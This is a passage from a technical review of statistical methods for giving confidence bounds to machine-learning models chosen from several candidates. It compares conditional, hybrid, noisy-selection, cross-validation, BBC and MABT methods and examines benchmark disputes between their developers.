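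The simplest version adds normal noise, as Guan's method does. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, select the candidate with the highest $\hat p_j + c\,\zeta_j$, where $\zeta_j$ is simulated noise with the same variance as the score's sampling error. They then center an ordinary interval on $\hat p_j - \zeta_j/c$ for that candidate. This interval is valid conditional on which candidate won, and its standard error is $\sqrt{1+1/c^2}$ times the usual one. The method is equivalent to splitting the data and using a share $1/(1+c^2)$ of it to choose the winner, so $c=1$ corresponds to an even split.

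Bakshi and colleagues do better by discarding less of the information in the scores. Their method selects candidate $j$ with probability

$$P(W=j \mid \text{scores}) = \frac{e^{\hat p_j/(\tau v)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\hat p_i/(\tau v)}} ,$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores. A small $\tau$ makes the highest scorer almost certain to win, and a large one makes the choice nearly random. Instead of setting $\tau$ directly, the developer chooses a budget $q$ for how much selection quality to give up. With $\tau = q/\ln K$, the selected candidate's score is on average at most $q\,v$ below the highest.

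The correction is straightforward because the developer knows the selection probabilities. Given the win and the other scores, the winner's score has a density proportional to the normal density times the probability of selecting that candidate at that score. A computer can invert this distribution numerically, as with the truncated one.

Suppose the ten models get 86, 84, 83, 82, 80, 80, 78, 77, 76 and 74 items right. With $q=1$, the method selects the first model with 64% probability and the second with 18%. The selected score averages 1.1 points below the highest, well within the budget of 3.6. If the first model wins, its lower bound is about 75%, compared with 67.6% without noise. This bound is similar to the hybrid one but also keeps its coverage conditional on which model wins. In exchange, the developer accepts a 36% chance of deploying a model without the top score, and two developers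 with the same data may deploy different models.

### Comparisons of width

Nearly all published comparisons measure the width of two-sided intervals, which is only partly relevant to a lower bound. Perry and colleagues criticize "infer-and-widen" methods, which keep the interval centered on the winning score and widen it. With ten equally good models, the winning score is below the true accuracy only once in 1,024 repetitions, so the upper half of such an interval almost never contains the true accuracy. An asymmetric interval can be narrower by cutting that upper half, without raising the lower end.

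The best possible symmetric interval is an "oracle" version, the narrowest one with the right coverage. Computing it requires knowing the true means, so nobody can use it in practice. In simulations with noisy selection among 100 equally good candidates, even the oracle was wider on average than an interval that used the noise to correct for selection. When the problem was to choose the largest of several correlated effects, the oracle was narrower than the conditional alternative, but no known method achieves the oracle's width.

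They also ran simulations without noise, in which one candidate differed from the rest by varying amounts. In every setting, the hybrid method gave narrower intervals than locally simultaneous inference, an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian that corrects only for plausible winners. The hybrid method performed so well with 100 candidates that they see little value in developing better symmetric intervals.

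Zrnic and Fithian compared 90% intervals for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, with correlations of 0 or 0.5. Some candidates tied for best, and the others trailed by four or eight times the width of a simultaneous margin. The zoom intervals were never wider than the locally simultaneous ones and were much narrower at the smaller gap. The hybrid intervals were about as wide as the zoom intervals, but wider with many candidates. The conditional intervals were often very wide and varied a lot.

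This design favors methods that ignore weak candidates. With ten independent candidates, even the smaller gap is about 10 standard errors, or 41 percentage points for models with a true accuracy of 0.80 tested on 100 items. Few developers have so many candidates this weak. Zrnic and Fithian themselves think the hybrid method is usually the strongest when the scores are normal with a known covariance. They suggest using the zoom correction for the hybrid method's simultaneous step, but have not tested the combination.

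The 2026 simulations by Bakshi and colleagues cover normal data, yes-or-no outcomes, Bradley-Terry rankings with draws, and measures of feature importance. Each experiment selected the top three candidates, with weak or strong separation between the third and fourth. The table shows how much longer the ordinary conditional intervals were than those from noisy selection with $q=1$.

| Data | Weak separation | Strong separation |
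|---|---|---|
| Normal | 453% longer | 99% longer |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 70% longer | 19% longer |
| Bradley-Terry rankings | 102% longer | 30% longer |
| Feature importance | 254% longer | 134% longer |

A few near-ties can dominate the average length of conditional intervals, so the exact percentages mean little and the comparison with other methods is more informative. The noisy-selection intervals were no longer than the zoom intervals, despite their stronger guarantee. In a separate experiment with normal data, the zoom intervals did not reach 95% coverage given the winner. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar length but selected clearly worse candidates. The experiments did not include the hybrid method, so they do not show how much shorter its intervals could be in return for its weaker guarantee.

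### Different goals need different corrections

A method that removes the winner's curse from the score does not necessarily give a good interval. Berman and colleagues distinguish seven goals an analyst may have. Six of them are low bias, low mean squared error and correct interval coverage, each counted once for the selected treatment and once for the truly best one. The seventh is low regret.

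In their simulations with two treatments, no method was best for all seven. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. It selects on each half of the data, scores the winner on the other half and averages the two results. But its intervals could cover too rarely in small samples, and a single split had better coverage. For small to moderate differences, they recommend the hybrid method to cover the selected treatment's mean, although its intervals were often wider than necessary. Selecting on all the data gave the lowest regret throughout.

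Correcting the bias can also add variance. If a company is testing whether a new version beats its current one, the added variance may be large enough that the test misses a real improvement.

Berman and colleagues also propose a procedure that first tests whether the leading treatments are nearly tied. With two treatments, it treats them as tied if their means differ by less than a threshold that grows very slowly with the sample size and is about 1.9 standard errors of the difference for 100 participants. The procedure then considers possible values for the better treatment's mean and reweights the observations to match each one, much as MABT does with test items. It rejects values that require more than a certain amount of reweighting. The preliminary test only determines this limit. In a tie, the limit comes from a distribution that allows for either treatment being the best.

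The procedure's coverage was close to 95% in all their simulations. They recommend it particularly for data like those from a commercial platform for online experiments, where most treatments have small effects or none. Their proof shows only that, for any fixed difference between the treatments, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. At any given sample size, there may still be a small difference for which the preliminary test is often wrong and coverage is not close to 95%. Andrews and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right coverage uniformly, which rules this out in large samples for a broad class of distributions.

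### Requirements for scores on a shared test set

The conditional, hybrid and noisy-selection methods assume that the scores are at least approximately jointly normal and that the analyst knows or can estimate their covariances. They also assume that each score is an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's performance, so the candidates must not have been trained on the items used to score them.

The correlation between scores on a shared test set changes the conditional bound considerably. Suppose that all the scores have the same standard error and every pair has correlation $\rho$. If the winner's score had been lower because its test items were harder, the runner-up's score would have been lower too. The winner could therefore have scored well below the runner-up's observed score and still have won. The cutoff moves down to

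$$\hat p_W - \frac{\hat p_W-\hat p_R}{1-\rho} .$$

When scores have a correlation of 0.75, a lead counts four times as much as it would if they were uncorrelated. In the ten-model example, this raises the conditional bound for a 2-point lead from 67.6% to 79.7%, above the 78.1% from the max-t correction. Correlation also tends to shrink leads, but only by half in this case, so on balance it still favors the conditional method.

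Zrnic and Fithian did not apply the conditional and hybrid methods to the two leaderboards because the dependence between the scores was hard to characterize. A developer who has every model's answers can estimate it. The estimated covariance between two models' accuracies is $(p_{ij} - p_i p_j)/n$, where $p_{ij}$ is the share of the $n$ items that both models get right, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their accuracies. The conditional bound needs only the winner's covariances with the other candidates. But if two models disagree on only two of 100 items, the estimate of $1-\rho$, and therefore the correction, depends on just those two items.

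The normal approximation can also fail badly when the top scores are close. The conditional bound of 67.6% is 5.3 standard errors below the winning score, and the normal curve is a poor approximation for counts out of 100 that far into the tail. Sood shows that the p-value rule works for many other distributions, with some randomization when the data are counts. For two independent models with 86 and 84 correct answers, using the binomial distribution and breaking ties at random gives a lower bound of about 49%.

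The hybrid method is less exposed because its simultaneous step limits how far into the tail it goes. But when Berman and colleagues repeated their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, its intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples, while the coverage of their own procedure stayed close to the nominal level.

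## First dispute: which performance should the interval cover?

An interval for a selected model can cover the performance of the trained model or the average performance of the procedure that produced it. Most authors who state a preference choose the trained model. Rink considers its performance the more relevant measure in many practical applications. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) agrees because "we care about the performance of a realized model".

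A company that retrains its spam filter every week, however, deploys a different model each time, so the average performance over training sets describes its situation better than the performance of any single model. Few people dispute that both quantities can be worth knowing. The harder question is whether a method that uses every item for both training and scoring can give a reliable interval for the trained model's performance.

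### What cross-validation estimates in linear regression

Bates and colleagues prove that in ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation score gives no indication of whether the model in hand is better or worse than the procedure's average model. They assume that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise of constant variance, that the developer fits the weights by least squares, and that performance is the squared error. Let $\widehat{\text{CV}}$ be the cross-validation estimate, $\theta_D$ the true error of the trained model and $X$ the feature values of all the training items. Then

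$$\widehat{\text{CV}} \;\perp\; \theta_D \;\mid\; X ,$$

which means that the two are independent once the features are given.

Least squares splits the information in the labels between the fitted weights and the residuals, which are the differences between the labels and the fitted values. The proof uses the classical fact that, with normal noise, the weights and the residuals are independent given the features. The true error depends only on the weights, because they determine every future prediction.

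The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. Suppose we add a weighted sum of the features, $x_i^\top\kappa$, to each label, with the same weights $\kappa$ for every label. Every least-squares fit then shifts its weights by exactly $\kappa$, whichever folds it uses, so all the held-out errors stay the same. The estimate is therefore unaffected by the part of the labels that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce, and the residuals are what remains.

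Bates and colleagues restate the result by imagining a second data set with the same feature values but fresh labels. The developer would learn just as much about the first model's error by cross-validating on the second data set as on the first.

This does not rule out an interval for the trained model, but the interval has to be wider. If the estimate and the true error vary independently around their averages, their variances add up:

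$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\text{CV}}-\theta_D)^2\big] \approx \text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\text{CV}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_D) .$$

An interval for the average error $\theta$ doesn't need to allow for variation in the true error between training sets. With 100 items and 20 normally distributed features, the average error is about 1.25 times the noise variance. In units of the noise variance, the standard deviation between training sets is about 0.09 for the true error and about 0.20 for the cross-validation estimate. An interval for the trained model's error must therefore be about 10% wider than one for the average.

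The same result holds for common bootstrap estimates of the error. It also holds for a single split into training and test data if the developer refits the model on all the data afterward. Bates and colleagues show that refitting makes the interval from the split slightly too narrow, even in large samples, but they don't consider this a practical concern.

The theorem covers only least squares, and the independence is weaker for other methods. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate and the true error had a small positive correlation. With ridge regression, which shrinks the weights, the correlation reached 15% in one example. Bates and colleagues suggest that the held-out items are "fresher" when the model overfits less.

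Their coverage experiments also suggest that the choice of target often matters less than the dependence between folds. They counted how often the same intervals missed each target, in simulations and on two real data sets. The two miss rates never differed by more than 6 percentage points for either the usual interval or their corrected one, and neither target was consistently harder to cover. In a lasso regression with 50 items, the corrected 90% interval missed the trained model's error 12% of the time and the average error 6% of the time. With 100 items, the figures were 5% and 8%.

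Bates and colleagues calibrated their interval to the trained model for a practical reason. They could use a held-out fold to measure how far the cross-validation estimate lies from a particular model's error, but they knew of no comparable way to measure how far the estimate lies from the average error over training sets.

### The models that cross-validation tests

Another possible target is the average performance of the models fitted during cross-validation. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) adopts this target and interprets it as the performance of a predictor that picks one of the fitted models at random. The target is convenient for theory because cross-validation tests these same models on the held-out items.

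More data does not always close the gap between these models and the final one. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) shows that when the number of features in a logistic regression grows in proportion to the number of items, K-fold cross-validation converges to the performance of a model trained on the smaller sets. Least squares behaves the same way. With one feature for every five items, the ten-fold cross-validation error approaches 1.29 times the noise variance as the data set grows, while the error of a model trained on all the data approaches 1.25 times. This gap makes a lower bound on performance more conservative.

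### Rink's coverage experiment

Rink tested directly whether BBC and the method of Bates and colleagues cover the trained model's performance, and compared them with MABT. Checking coverage for one particular model requires recomputing the interval many times on new data while keeping the model the same. This is easy for MABT, because the evaluation items are not used in training, but practically impossible for the other two, because any change in the data also changes the fitted coefficients.

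The experiment uses the same kind of data, reserve sample and 100 lasso penalty settings as the main lasso simulations. This time, Rink drew one learning set of 360 items for the whole experiment, then 100,000 evaluation sets of 40 items each.

For MABT, Rink cross-validated the candidates on the learning set and kept the 26 whose scores were within one standard error of the best. Rink then selected the model with the highest accuracy on each evaluation set and computed its lower bound. For the other two methods, Rink merged the learning set with each evaluation set, cross-validated all 100 settings on the 400 items and computed each method's bound for the best setting. BBC used 10,000 resamples, and the method of Bates and colleagues used 50 repetitions.

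Rink then calculated coverage separately for each setting that had won at least 1,000 times, using 1,000 randomly chosen runs for each. This left 24 settings for MABT and 59 for the other two methods. The averages below give every setting equal weight, however often it won.

In a second version, the relationship between features and labels was half as strong in the evaluation sets and the reserve sample as in the learning set. This imitates a change in conditions after the developer collected the learning data.

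| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest for any setting | Mean coverage after the shift | Lowest after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 90.4% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| Bates and colleagues | 94.4% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 85.7% |
| MABT | 95.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 95.3% |

Rink concludes that MABT maintains the intended coverage for the trained model, but that BBC and the method of Bates and colleagues do not. Tsamardinos and colleagues, however, found in their own experiments that BBC's intervals were mostly conservative.

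### Objections to the experiment

For the two cross-validation methods, the experiment fixes the penalty setting but lets the coefficients vary. Rink acknowledges this and presumes that fixing the coefficients too would only make coverage worse. This is not necessarily true, because the coverage for a setting is an average over all the models that the setting produced. Separating those models would reveal lower coverage for some and higher coverage for others, but the average would stay the same.

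The single learning set is a more serious weakness. Each run replaces all the data used for the MABT interval, but only 10% of the data used for the other two methods. Suppose, to simplify, that the held-out predictions come from one fixed model with an accuracy of 78%, and that a bound has exactly 95% coverage over completely new data sets. The 360 fixed items then account for nine tenths of the variance of the score. On about five learning sets out of six, the bound would cover in more than 99% of runs, while on a few it would hardly ever cover. About one learning set in ten would produce coverage of 90.4% or less.

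In the actual experiment, the fitted models change somewhat from run to run, so the outcome depends less on the learning set. Even so, 100,000 runs on one learning set provide much less evidence about the cross-validation methods than a reader might expect. Using a few hundred learning sets, with fewer evaluation sets for each, would have been more informative.

Measuring coverage given the winner is also a stricter test than the one BBC's developers used, which pooled the results over all winners. But this can't explain BBC's shortfall, because its highest coverage in the 59 settings was 94.7%, and any weighted average would therefore also be below 95%.

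The weighting does matter for the method of Bates and colleagues. Its coverage averaged 95.9% for the 28 lightest penalties and 93.0% for the 31 heavier ones, so its overall coverage depends on how often each setting won. Its mean of 94.4% falls within the range that Rink accepts for 1,000 runs. The method does not correct for selection, and here it had to cover the winner among 100 settings, so some of the shortfall may come from the winner's curse.

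Rink attributes the low coverage to cross-validation's focus on average performance, but did not count how often the same bounds covered that average. If the bounds missed it just as often, the choice of target would not be the cause. Bates and colleagues counted both, and their experiments give little reason to expect the two coverage rates to differ much for lasso models.

The design of the shift scenario favors MABT. The target is performance under the new conditions, and MABT computes its bound entirely from 40 items collected under those conditions. The cross-validation methods take nine tenths of their data from the old conditions. Rink notes that they lost coverage although only a tenth of their data came from a different distribution, but that tenth is the part that matches the target. An ordinary Wilson bound for a single model on the same 40 items would have the same advantage as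 MABT, so the result supports testing on current data more than it supports MABT.

The reported drop in coverage, only about three points, is also puzzlingly small. By a rough calculation, halving the strength of the relationship lowers the accuracy of a typical model in this experiment from about 78% to 71%. The cross-validation score would fall by less than one point, because most of the items are old, so the bounds should usually be too high. Without an explanation, the figures are a poor guide to how much such a shift harms cross-validation.

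The experiment also reports coverage but not how tight the bounds are. At an accuracy of 78%, a Wald bound is 10.8 points below the score with 40 items and 3.4 points below it with 400. So although MABT is reliable here, its bound is much lower than a method using all 400 items could give.

The case for MABT remains fairly strong despite these objections. Its coverage was close to 95% for every winning model, although its theory guarantees this only on average over winners and only for large evaluation sets. The case against BBC is weaker, but in one example BBC's lower bound was too high about twice as often as intended, so a developer can't assume that the extra width of BBC's intervals always makes them safe. The evidence on the method of Bates and colleagues shows at most a small shortfall when conditions stay the same. None of the results establishes that cross-validation intervals fail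 because they estimate the wrong quantity.

### The truly best candidate

Two other targets are easy to confuse with the selected model's performance. Suppose again that there are ten fixed models, one with a true accuracy of 90% and nine with 80%, and the developer chooses among them using 100 items. The developer will pick one of the 80% models about 14% of the time.

| Target | Value in the example | Question it answers |
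|---|---|---|
| Performance of the selected model | 90% or 80%, depending on which model won | How good is the model that the developer will deploy? |
| Average performance of the procedure, including selection | 88.6% | How good are the models that this way of choosing delivers? |
| Performance of the truly best candidate | 90% | How good is the best of these models, whichever it is? |
| Set of models likely to contain the best one | A list of models | Which models can the developer rule out? |

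The performance of the truly best candidate matters to someone who wants to know how far a field has advanced, or whether any of several approaches is good enough to pursue. A valid lower bound for the selected model is also valid for the best candidate, which is at least as good, but a valid lower bound for the best candidate may be too high for the selected model. If a method always reported a lower bound of 85%, the bound would always hold for the best candidate but would fail for the selected model in the 14% of cases where a weaker candidate was selected.

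Simultaneous lower bounds can be used for both the best candidate's performance and the selected model's. If all of them hold, the highest one is a valid lower bound for the best candidate, even when it belongs to a model that was not selected. For the selected model, the developer has to use that model's own bound.

### A set of models that may be the best

*Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) gives a method for finding the models that could plausibly be the best. In the simplest version, the developer fits all the candidates on a training set and compares them on a test set. For each model $m$, the method tests the hypothesis that no other fitted model has a lower true error, and keeps $m$ unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

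The test works with differences on individual items. Let $\bar\xi_{mj}$ be the average error of model $m$ minus that of model $j$ on the $n$ test items, and $\hat\sigma_{mj}$ the standard deviation of the individual differences. The test statistic is the strongest evidence that any rival is better:

$$T_m = \max_{j \ne m} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar\xi_{mj}}{\hat\sigma_{mj}} .$$

To find out how large $T_m$ could be by chance, the method subtracts the average from each set of differences, multiplies every item's differences by a random normal number and recomputes the maximum. Each item gets the same random number in all the comparisons, which preserves the correlations between them. The method repeats these steps many times (200 in the experiments). The p-value is the share of the recomputed maxima that exceed $T_m$, and the model stays in the set if the p-value is above 5%.

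Working with differences makes the method sensitive when models agree on most items. Suppose there are two models, and they get 86 and 80 of 100 items right. If they disagree on eight items and the first model is right on seven of them, $T$ for the second model is 2.17 and its p-value is about 1.5%, so it drops out. If they disagree on 26 items and the first is right on 16, $T$ is 1.18 and the p-value is about 12%, so both models stay.

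Lei proves that as the test set grows, the confidence set contains the best fitted model with a probability of at least 95% and excludes clearly worse models. The proof treats the training data as fixed, so it applies to the trained models themselves. A second version uses V-fold cross-validation and compares the average performance of the models that each setting produces. Lei justifies the 95% for this version only under a simplification that ignores the dependence between folds.

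Simulations support the cross-validated version. They used 200 items, 200 features and 50 lasso penalties in four scenarios with 100 data sets each. The set of settings the method kept included the best one almost exactly 95% of the time, and its median size was four or five. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the method kept five of 50 settings. One of these gave a simpler model than the winner, with almost the same cross-validation error.

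Lei recommends this choice to developers who want an interpretable model. The difference in training size matters here too, because a lasso trained on more items needs a smaller penalty. Lei therefore multiplies the chosen penalty by $\sqrt{1-1/V}$, or about 0.89 with five folds, before the final fit on all the data.

The set does not indicate how good its members are. If ten models all guess at random, most will usually remain in the set, although none is useful. A developer who picks a model from the set still needs an interval for its performance.

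## Second dispute: which method wins when data are scarce?

The developers of BBC and MABT both target small data sets, and each group reports that its own method does best. Paraschakis and colleagues conclude from a 2024 benchmark that BBC and its faster variant BBC-F "dominate all other methods in all metrics measured". The benchmark included MABT, whose bound covered the true performance only 19% of the time on one data set. Rink, whose 2025 thesis does not cite the benchmark, concludes that MABT has "practically no drawbacks" and helps even more when data are scarce.

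### How the benchmark worked

The benchmark concerns automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program tries many configurations and keeps the best. Paraschakis and colleagues used JADBio, a commercial program that combines feature selection with logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and random forests. It cross-validated 766 configurations on each sample and compared them by AUC. The samples came from 11 OpenML data sets, with 100 samples from each. Each sample had 50 items for five of the data sets and 500 for the other six.

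For every sample, they computed ten one-sided 95% bounds from the same prediction matrix. The methods differ in which rows of the matrix they use to choose the winner:

- BBC and BBC-F choose it on all the rows. The naive bootstrap, included as a baseline, resamples the selected model's predictions and ignores the selection.
- Three methods choose one configuration on part of the rows and compute its bound on the rest. They are bootstrap tilting for a single model and two standard formulas for the error of an AUC, DeLong and Hanley-McNeil.
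- MABT keeps the top 10% of configurations (about 77) on the first part and chooses among them on the rest. So do "10p" versions of the previous three methods.

### Results on real data

The table gives the range of coverage across data sets and the average tightness. The last column is the average rank that Paraschakis and colleagues calculated.

| Method | Coverage, 50 items | Tightness, 50 items | Coverage, 500 items | Tightness, 500 items | Rank |
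|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 93% to 97% | 0.20 | 92% to 100% | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| BBC-F | 90% to 95% | 0.18 | 93% to 99% | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| MABT | 19% to 94% | 0.07 | 91% to 100% | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Hanley-McNeil | 64% to 87% | 0.16 | 82% to 97% | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| Tilting | 11% to 89% | 0.01 | 87% to 99% | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| Tilting, 10p | 21% to 100% | 0.09 | 94% to 100% | 0.10 | 5.8 |
| DeLong | 64% to 87% | 0.21 | 82% to 97% | 0.05 | 5.9 |
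| DeLong, 10p | 24% to 59% | 0.03 | 84% to 99% | 0.07 | 6.9 |
| Hanley-McNeil, 10p | 9% to 41% | −0.08 | 71% to 94% | 0.04 | 8.0 |
| Naive bootstrap | 28% to 44% | −0.03 | 59% to 90% | 0.01 | 9.0 |

The tightness averages for 50 items leave out the data set *musk*, on which only BBC and BBC-F produced a result. Their bounds there were within 0.01 of the true AUC on average, which suggests the task was almost trivial.

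The naive bootstrap failed badly. With 50 items, its average lower bound was above the true performance on all four data sets where it ran. With 500 items, the average bound was at most 0.03 below the true performance.

With 500 items, MABT's coverage was as good as BBC's, at 573 of 600 runs (95.5%) compared with 578. But MABT's bounds were about 3 points lower, and so less tight. BBC's advantage is expected, because it scores the winner on all 500 items, while MABT has only its evaluation rows and must also correct for 77 candidates.

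BBC also selected slightly better models, with an average AUC of 0.857 on the reserve items across the real data, against 0.850 for MABT and the 10p methods. The serious disagreement about coverage concerns the samples of 50 items, where MABT's coverage was 93% and 94% on two data sets but only 19% and 52% on two others.

### Results on simulated data

Paraschakis and colleagues also simulated prediction matrices with 50 or 500 items and 100 or 500 candidates. The candidates' true AUCs averaged 0.6 or 0.8, and the smaller class made up 50% or 10% of the items. They generated 200 data sets for each of the 16 combinations.

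| Simulated data | BBC coverage | BBC tightness | MABT coverage | MABT tightness | Naive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, equal classes | 98% to 100% | 0.04 | 93% to 98% | 0.05 | 69% to 79% |
| 500 items, 10% in smaller class | 97% to 100% | 0.08 | 81% to 85% | 0.05 | 42% to 67% |
| 50 items, equal classes | 99% to 100% | 0.19 | no result | no result | no result |
| 50 items, 10% in smaller class | 97% to 100% | 0.37 | no result | no result | no result |

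The simulation isolates the effect of unequal classes. With 500 items and equal classes, MABT worked as intended, and its bounds were only about one point lower than BBC's. When the smaller class shrank to 50 items, MABT missed more than three times as often as it should.

The naive bootstrap's coverage fell by 5 to 13 points when the number of candidates rose from 100 to 500. This drop is due to the winner's curse, and the simulation probably exaggerates the effect. Paraschakis and colleagues describe drawing each candidate's predictions separately, given the labels, so the candidates seem to have been independent apart from sharing the labels, with no items that were hard for all of them. Real configurations have much more in common. Independence also removes MABT's advantage over simpler corrections.

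The simulated rankings exclude the smallest samples. Paraschakis and colleagues ranked methods only in settings where all ten produced a result, and no setting with 50 items qualified. BBC's perfect average rank of 1.0 in the simulations therefore comes only from data sets with 500 items.

### What BBC's coverage costs at 50 items

BBC's bounds on 50 items were usually valid but often uninformative. On the credit-risk data set *credit-g*, the average bound was 0.24 below the true AUC. A model with a true AUC of 0.75 would get a bound of about 0.51, barely better than guessing. For a single fixed model with that AUC, the Hanley-McNeil formula puts the bound only 0.12 to 0.13 below the score. The selection and BBC's tendency to give wide intervals account for the rest of the gap.

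In the simulations with five items in the smaller class, the average distance reached 0.43. At that distance, only a model with a true AUC above 0.93 would get an average bound better than guessing. Coverage of 97% to 100% is less impressive with bounds this low. BBC avoids false assurance here, but a developer may learn little more than that the sample is too small.

### Why the MABT simulations came out differently

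The simulations by Rink and Brannath hardly overlap with the benchmark. All their data sets had balanced classes, and their evaluation sets contained 50 or 100 items for accuracy and 100 or 150 for AUC. The benchmark used only AUC, and many of its data sets were unbalanced.

Paraschakis and colleagues do not report how they divided the data for MABT. If they used the 25% evaluation share of the original simulations, a sample of 50 items would have left 12 or 13 for evaluation. In *credit-g*, 30% of the items belong to the smaller class, so about four of the evaluation items would have come from that class. Four items of one class and nine of the other form only 36 pairs for computing the AUC, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 when the true AUC is 0.75.

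The two sets of experiments agree where they overlap. The benchmark's simulations with 500 items used a quarter of them, 125, for evaluation, which is close to the size of Rink and Brannath's evaluation sets for AUC. In those simulations, when the classes were of equal size, MABT covered 93% to 98% of the time, which is compatible with the coverage slightly above 95% that Rink and Brannath found. Both groups also found that DeLong bounds for a single model covered too rarely.

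Small evaluation sets also explain why MABT sometimes failed to run. If about 15% of the items belong to the smaller class, as in *musk*, an evaluation set of 12 contains about two of them. About one in nine bootstrap resamples would then include neither, and their AUC would be undefined.

In the simulations with 50 items and equal classes, a more likely cause is that the best of many candidates ranked every evaluation pair correctly. Tilting then has nothing to reweight, and the Clopper-Pearson bound that Rink and Brannath suggest as a substitute works only for accuracy. The DeLong results fit this explanation. When the ranking is perfect, the DeLong formula gives a standard error of zero and a lower bound of 1. With 500 candidates averaging an AUC of 0.8, the 10p version of DeLong never covered the true AUC in 200 runs, and its bounds were 0.11 too high on average.

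In the benchmark, Paraschakis and colleagues also changed MABT's procedure by applying it to the cross-validation matrix instead of refitting the preselected models and scoring them on separate items. Most evaluation items had therefore helped to train the models that predicted the other evaluation items, which violates an assumption of MABT's theory. This violation can't be the main reason for the failures, because coverage was good on the real data with 500 items and poor in the unbalanced simulations, which involved no training.

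The preselection rule may also have hurt MABT. Keeping the top 10% of 766 configurations requires a correction for 77 models, while the one-standard-error rule might have kept fewer.

The benchmark used the version that Rink and Brannath posted in February 2023. The later version in Rink's thesis comes somewhat closer to 95%, but Rink tested it on evaluation sets of 40 items or more, so whether it would do better on a dozen is unclear.

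### An implausible result

Some of the worst results for 50 items probably reflect a numerical failure. On *credit-g*, single-model tilting covered the true AUC 11% of the time, and its lower bound was on average 0.23 too high. For a model chosen on other rows, the evaluation score should be about right on average and the lower bound should be below it, so ordinary sampling error can't put the average bound that far above the true AUC.

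For models chosen in the same way, DeLong bounds averaged 0.23 below the true AUC on *credit-g*. The two methods' bounds therefore differed by 0.46, nearly half of the AUC scale. On *phoneme*, they differed by 0.35.

MABT's coverage was only 19% and 52% on these two data sets. It uses the same tilting step, so the same fault may explain its results. If so, the figures do not measure how well the statistical method works on small samples. They still matter to anyone using that code, because a badly wrong bound is more dangerous than an error that stops the program.

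### Were the 10p methods corrected?

The 10p versions of the standard methods choose among about 77 configurations on the evaluation rows, so they need a correction for that choice. Rink and Brannath used the Šidák correction. Paraschakis and colleagues used Rink and Brannath's code but do not say whether the correction was on.

Picking the best of 77 configurations inflates the score, so without a correction the 10p bound should be closer to the truth than the single-model bound. On the six data sets with 500 items, the 10p tilting bound was always further from the truth than the single-model bound. The 10p DeLong bound was further on five and equally far on the sixth, so both methods seem to have been corrected. The 10p Hanley-McNeil bound was closer on all six, as expected without a correction.

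An example from Rink and Brannath suggests the same thing. In their breast tissue data, the evaluation AUC was 99.4% for both the single best model and the best of several. The Šidák correction should have lowered the Hanley-McNeil bound in the second case, but the bound rose from 98.7% to 98.8%. The correction may never have taken effect for this method. If so, the 9% coverage on *credit-g* is not evidence against a properly corrected Hanley-McNeil bound.

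### How the scoring affects the winner

The claim that BBC-F matches BBC is doubtful for very small samples, where BBC-F has at most ten folds to resample. BBC-F passed the benchmark's test on four of the five data sets with 50 items, but with 100 runs per data set, an observed coverage of 91% is enough to pass. Pooling the five data sets gives a stricter test. BBC-F's intervals contained the true performance in only 462 of the 500 pooled runs (92.4%), compared with 478 (95.6%) for BBC. If BBC-F's true coverage were 95% and the runs were independent, a count as low as 462 would occur less than 1% of the time.

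Paraschakis and colleagues average tightness over all runs, so a method's score improves when its bound lands above the truth. In a made-up example, method A's bound is always 0.05 below the truth, while method B's is 0.06 below it in 91 runs out of 100 and 0.10 above it in the other nine. The average tightness is 0.050 for A and 0.046 for B. Both pass the coverage test, so the benchmark would rank B higher, even though B's bound is further below the truth than A's when it covers and is wrong in 9% of runs.

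The ranking rule limits this problem by placing methods with significantly low coverage behind all the others. MABT's average tightness of 0.07 with 50 items therefore did not help its ranking on the two data sets where it failed. That average is also meaningless because it mixes bounds far above the truth with bounds far below it.

Rink leaves out runs in which the bound misses, but this too can make a bad method look good. A developer who reports the score itself as the lower bound is wrong about half the time. If the score is normally distributed, that bound is on average only 0.8 standard errors below the truth when it covers. A valid 95% bound is on average 1.75 standard errors below when it covers, so the useless method appears more than twice as tight.

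Rink's head-to-head rule, under which a bound that covers beats one that misses, does not fully solve this. Simply reporting the score as the bound would win 50% of the comparisons with the valid bound and lose 45%, and both bounds would miss in the remaining 5%. To guard against such results, Rink calls it unfair to compare against methods that cover too rarely.

The effect is small in Rink's own results. Even if the single-model Wilson bound is counted as the winner of every run that MABT missed, MABT still wins 52% of the lasso runs and 57% of the random forest runs, about three percentage points less than when the missed runs are left out.

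The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, can combine coverage and tightness in one number without either problem. Here it adds one unit for each point by which the bound is below the truth and 19 units for each point by which it is above. With this 19-to-1 ratio, the 95% bound has the lowest average loss among bounds set a fixed distance below a normally distributed score. In the made-up example, the average loss is 0.05 for A and 0.23 for B. Using the score itself as the bound gives an average loss of 8.0 standard errors, compared with 2.1 for the valid bound. Neither group used such a loss.

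### Who ran the tests

Each side tested its own method against its rival's. Three of the benchmark's four authors work for the company behind JADBio, and one of them, Tsamardinos, was first author of the paper that introduced BBC. Rink and Brannath developed MABT, and Rink ran the experiment in which BBC covered too rarely. These ties do not make either set of results wrong, but developers know how to set up their own method and may miss a fault in another group's code. The tilting results on *credit-g* may be an example.

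There appears to be no independent comparison of BBC and MABT. The large 2025 benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues is independent of both groups, but neither BBC nor MABT was among the three interval methods it applied to tuned models.

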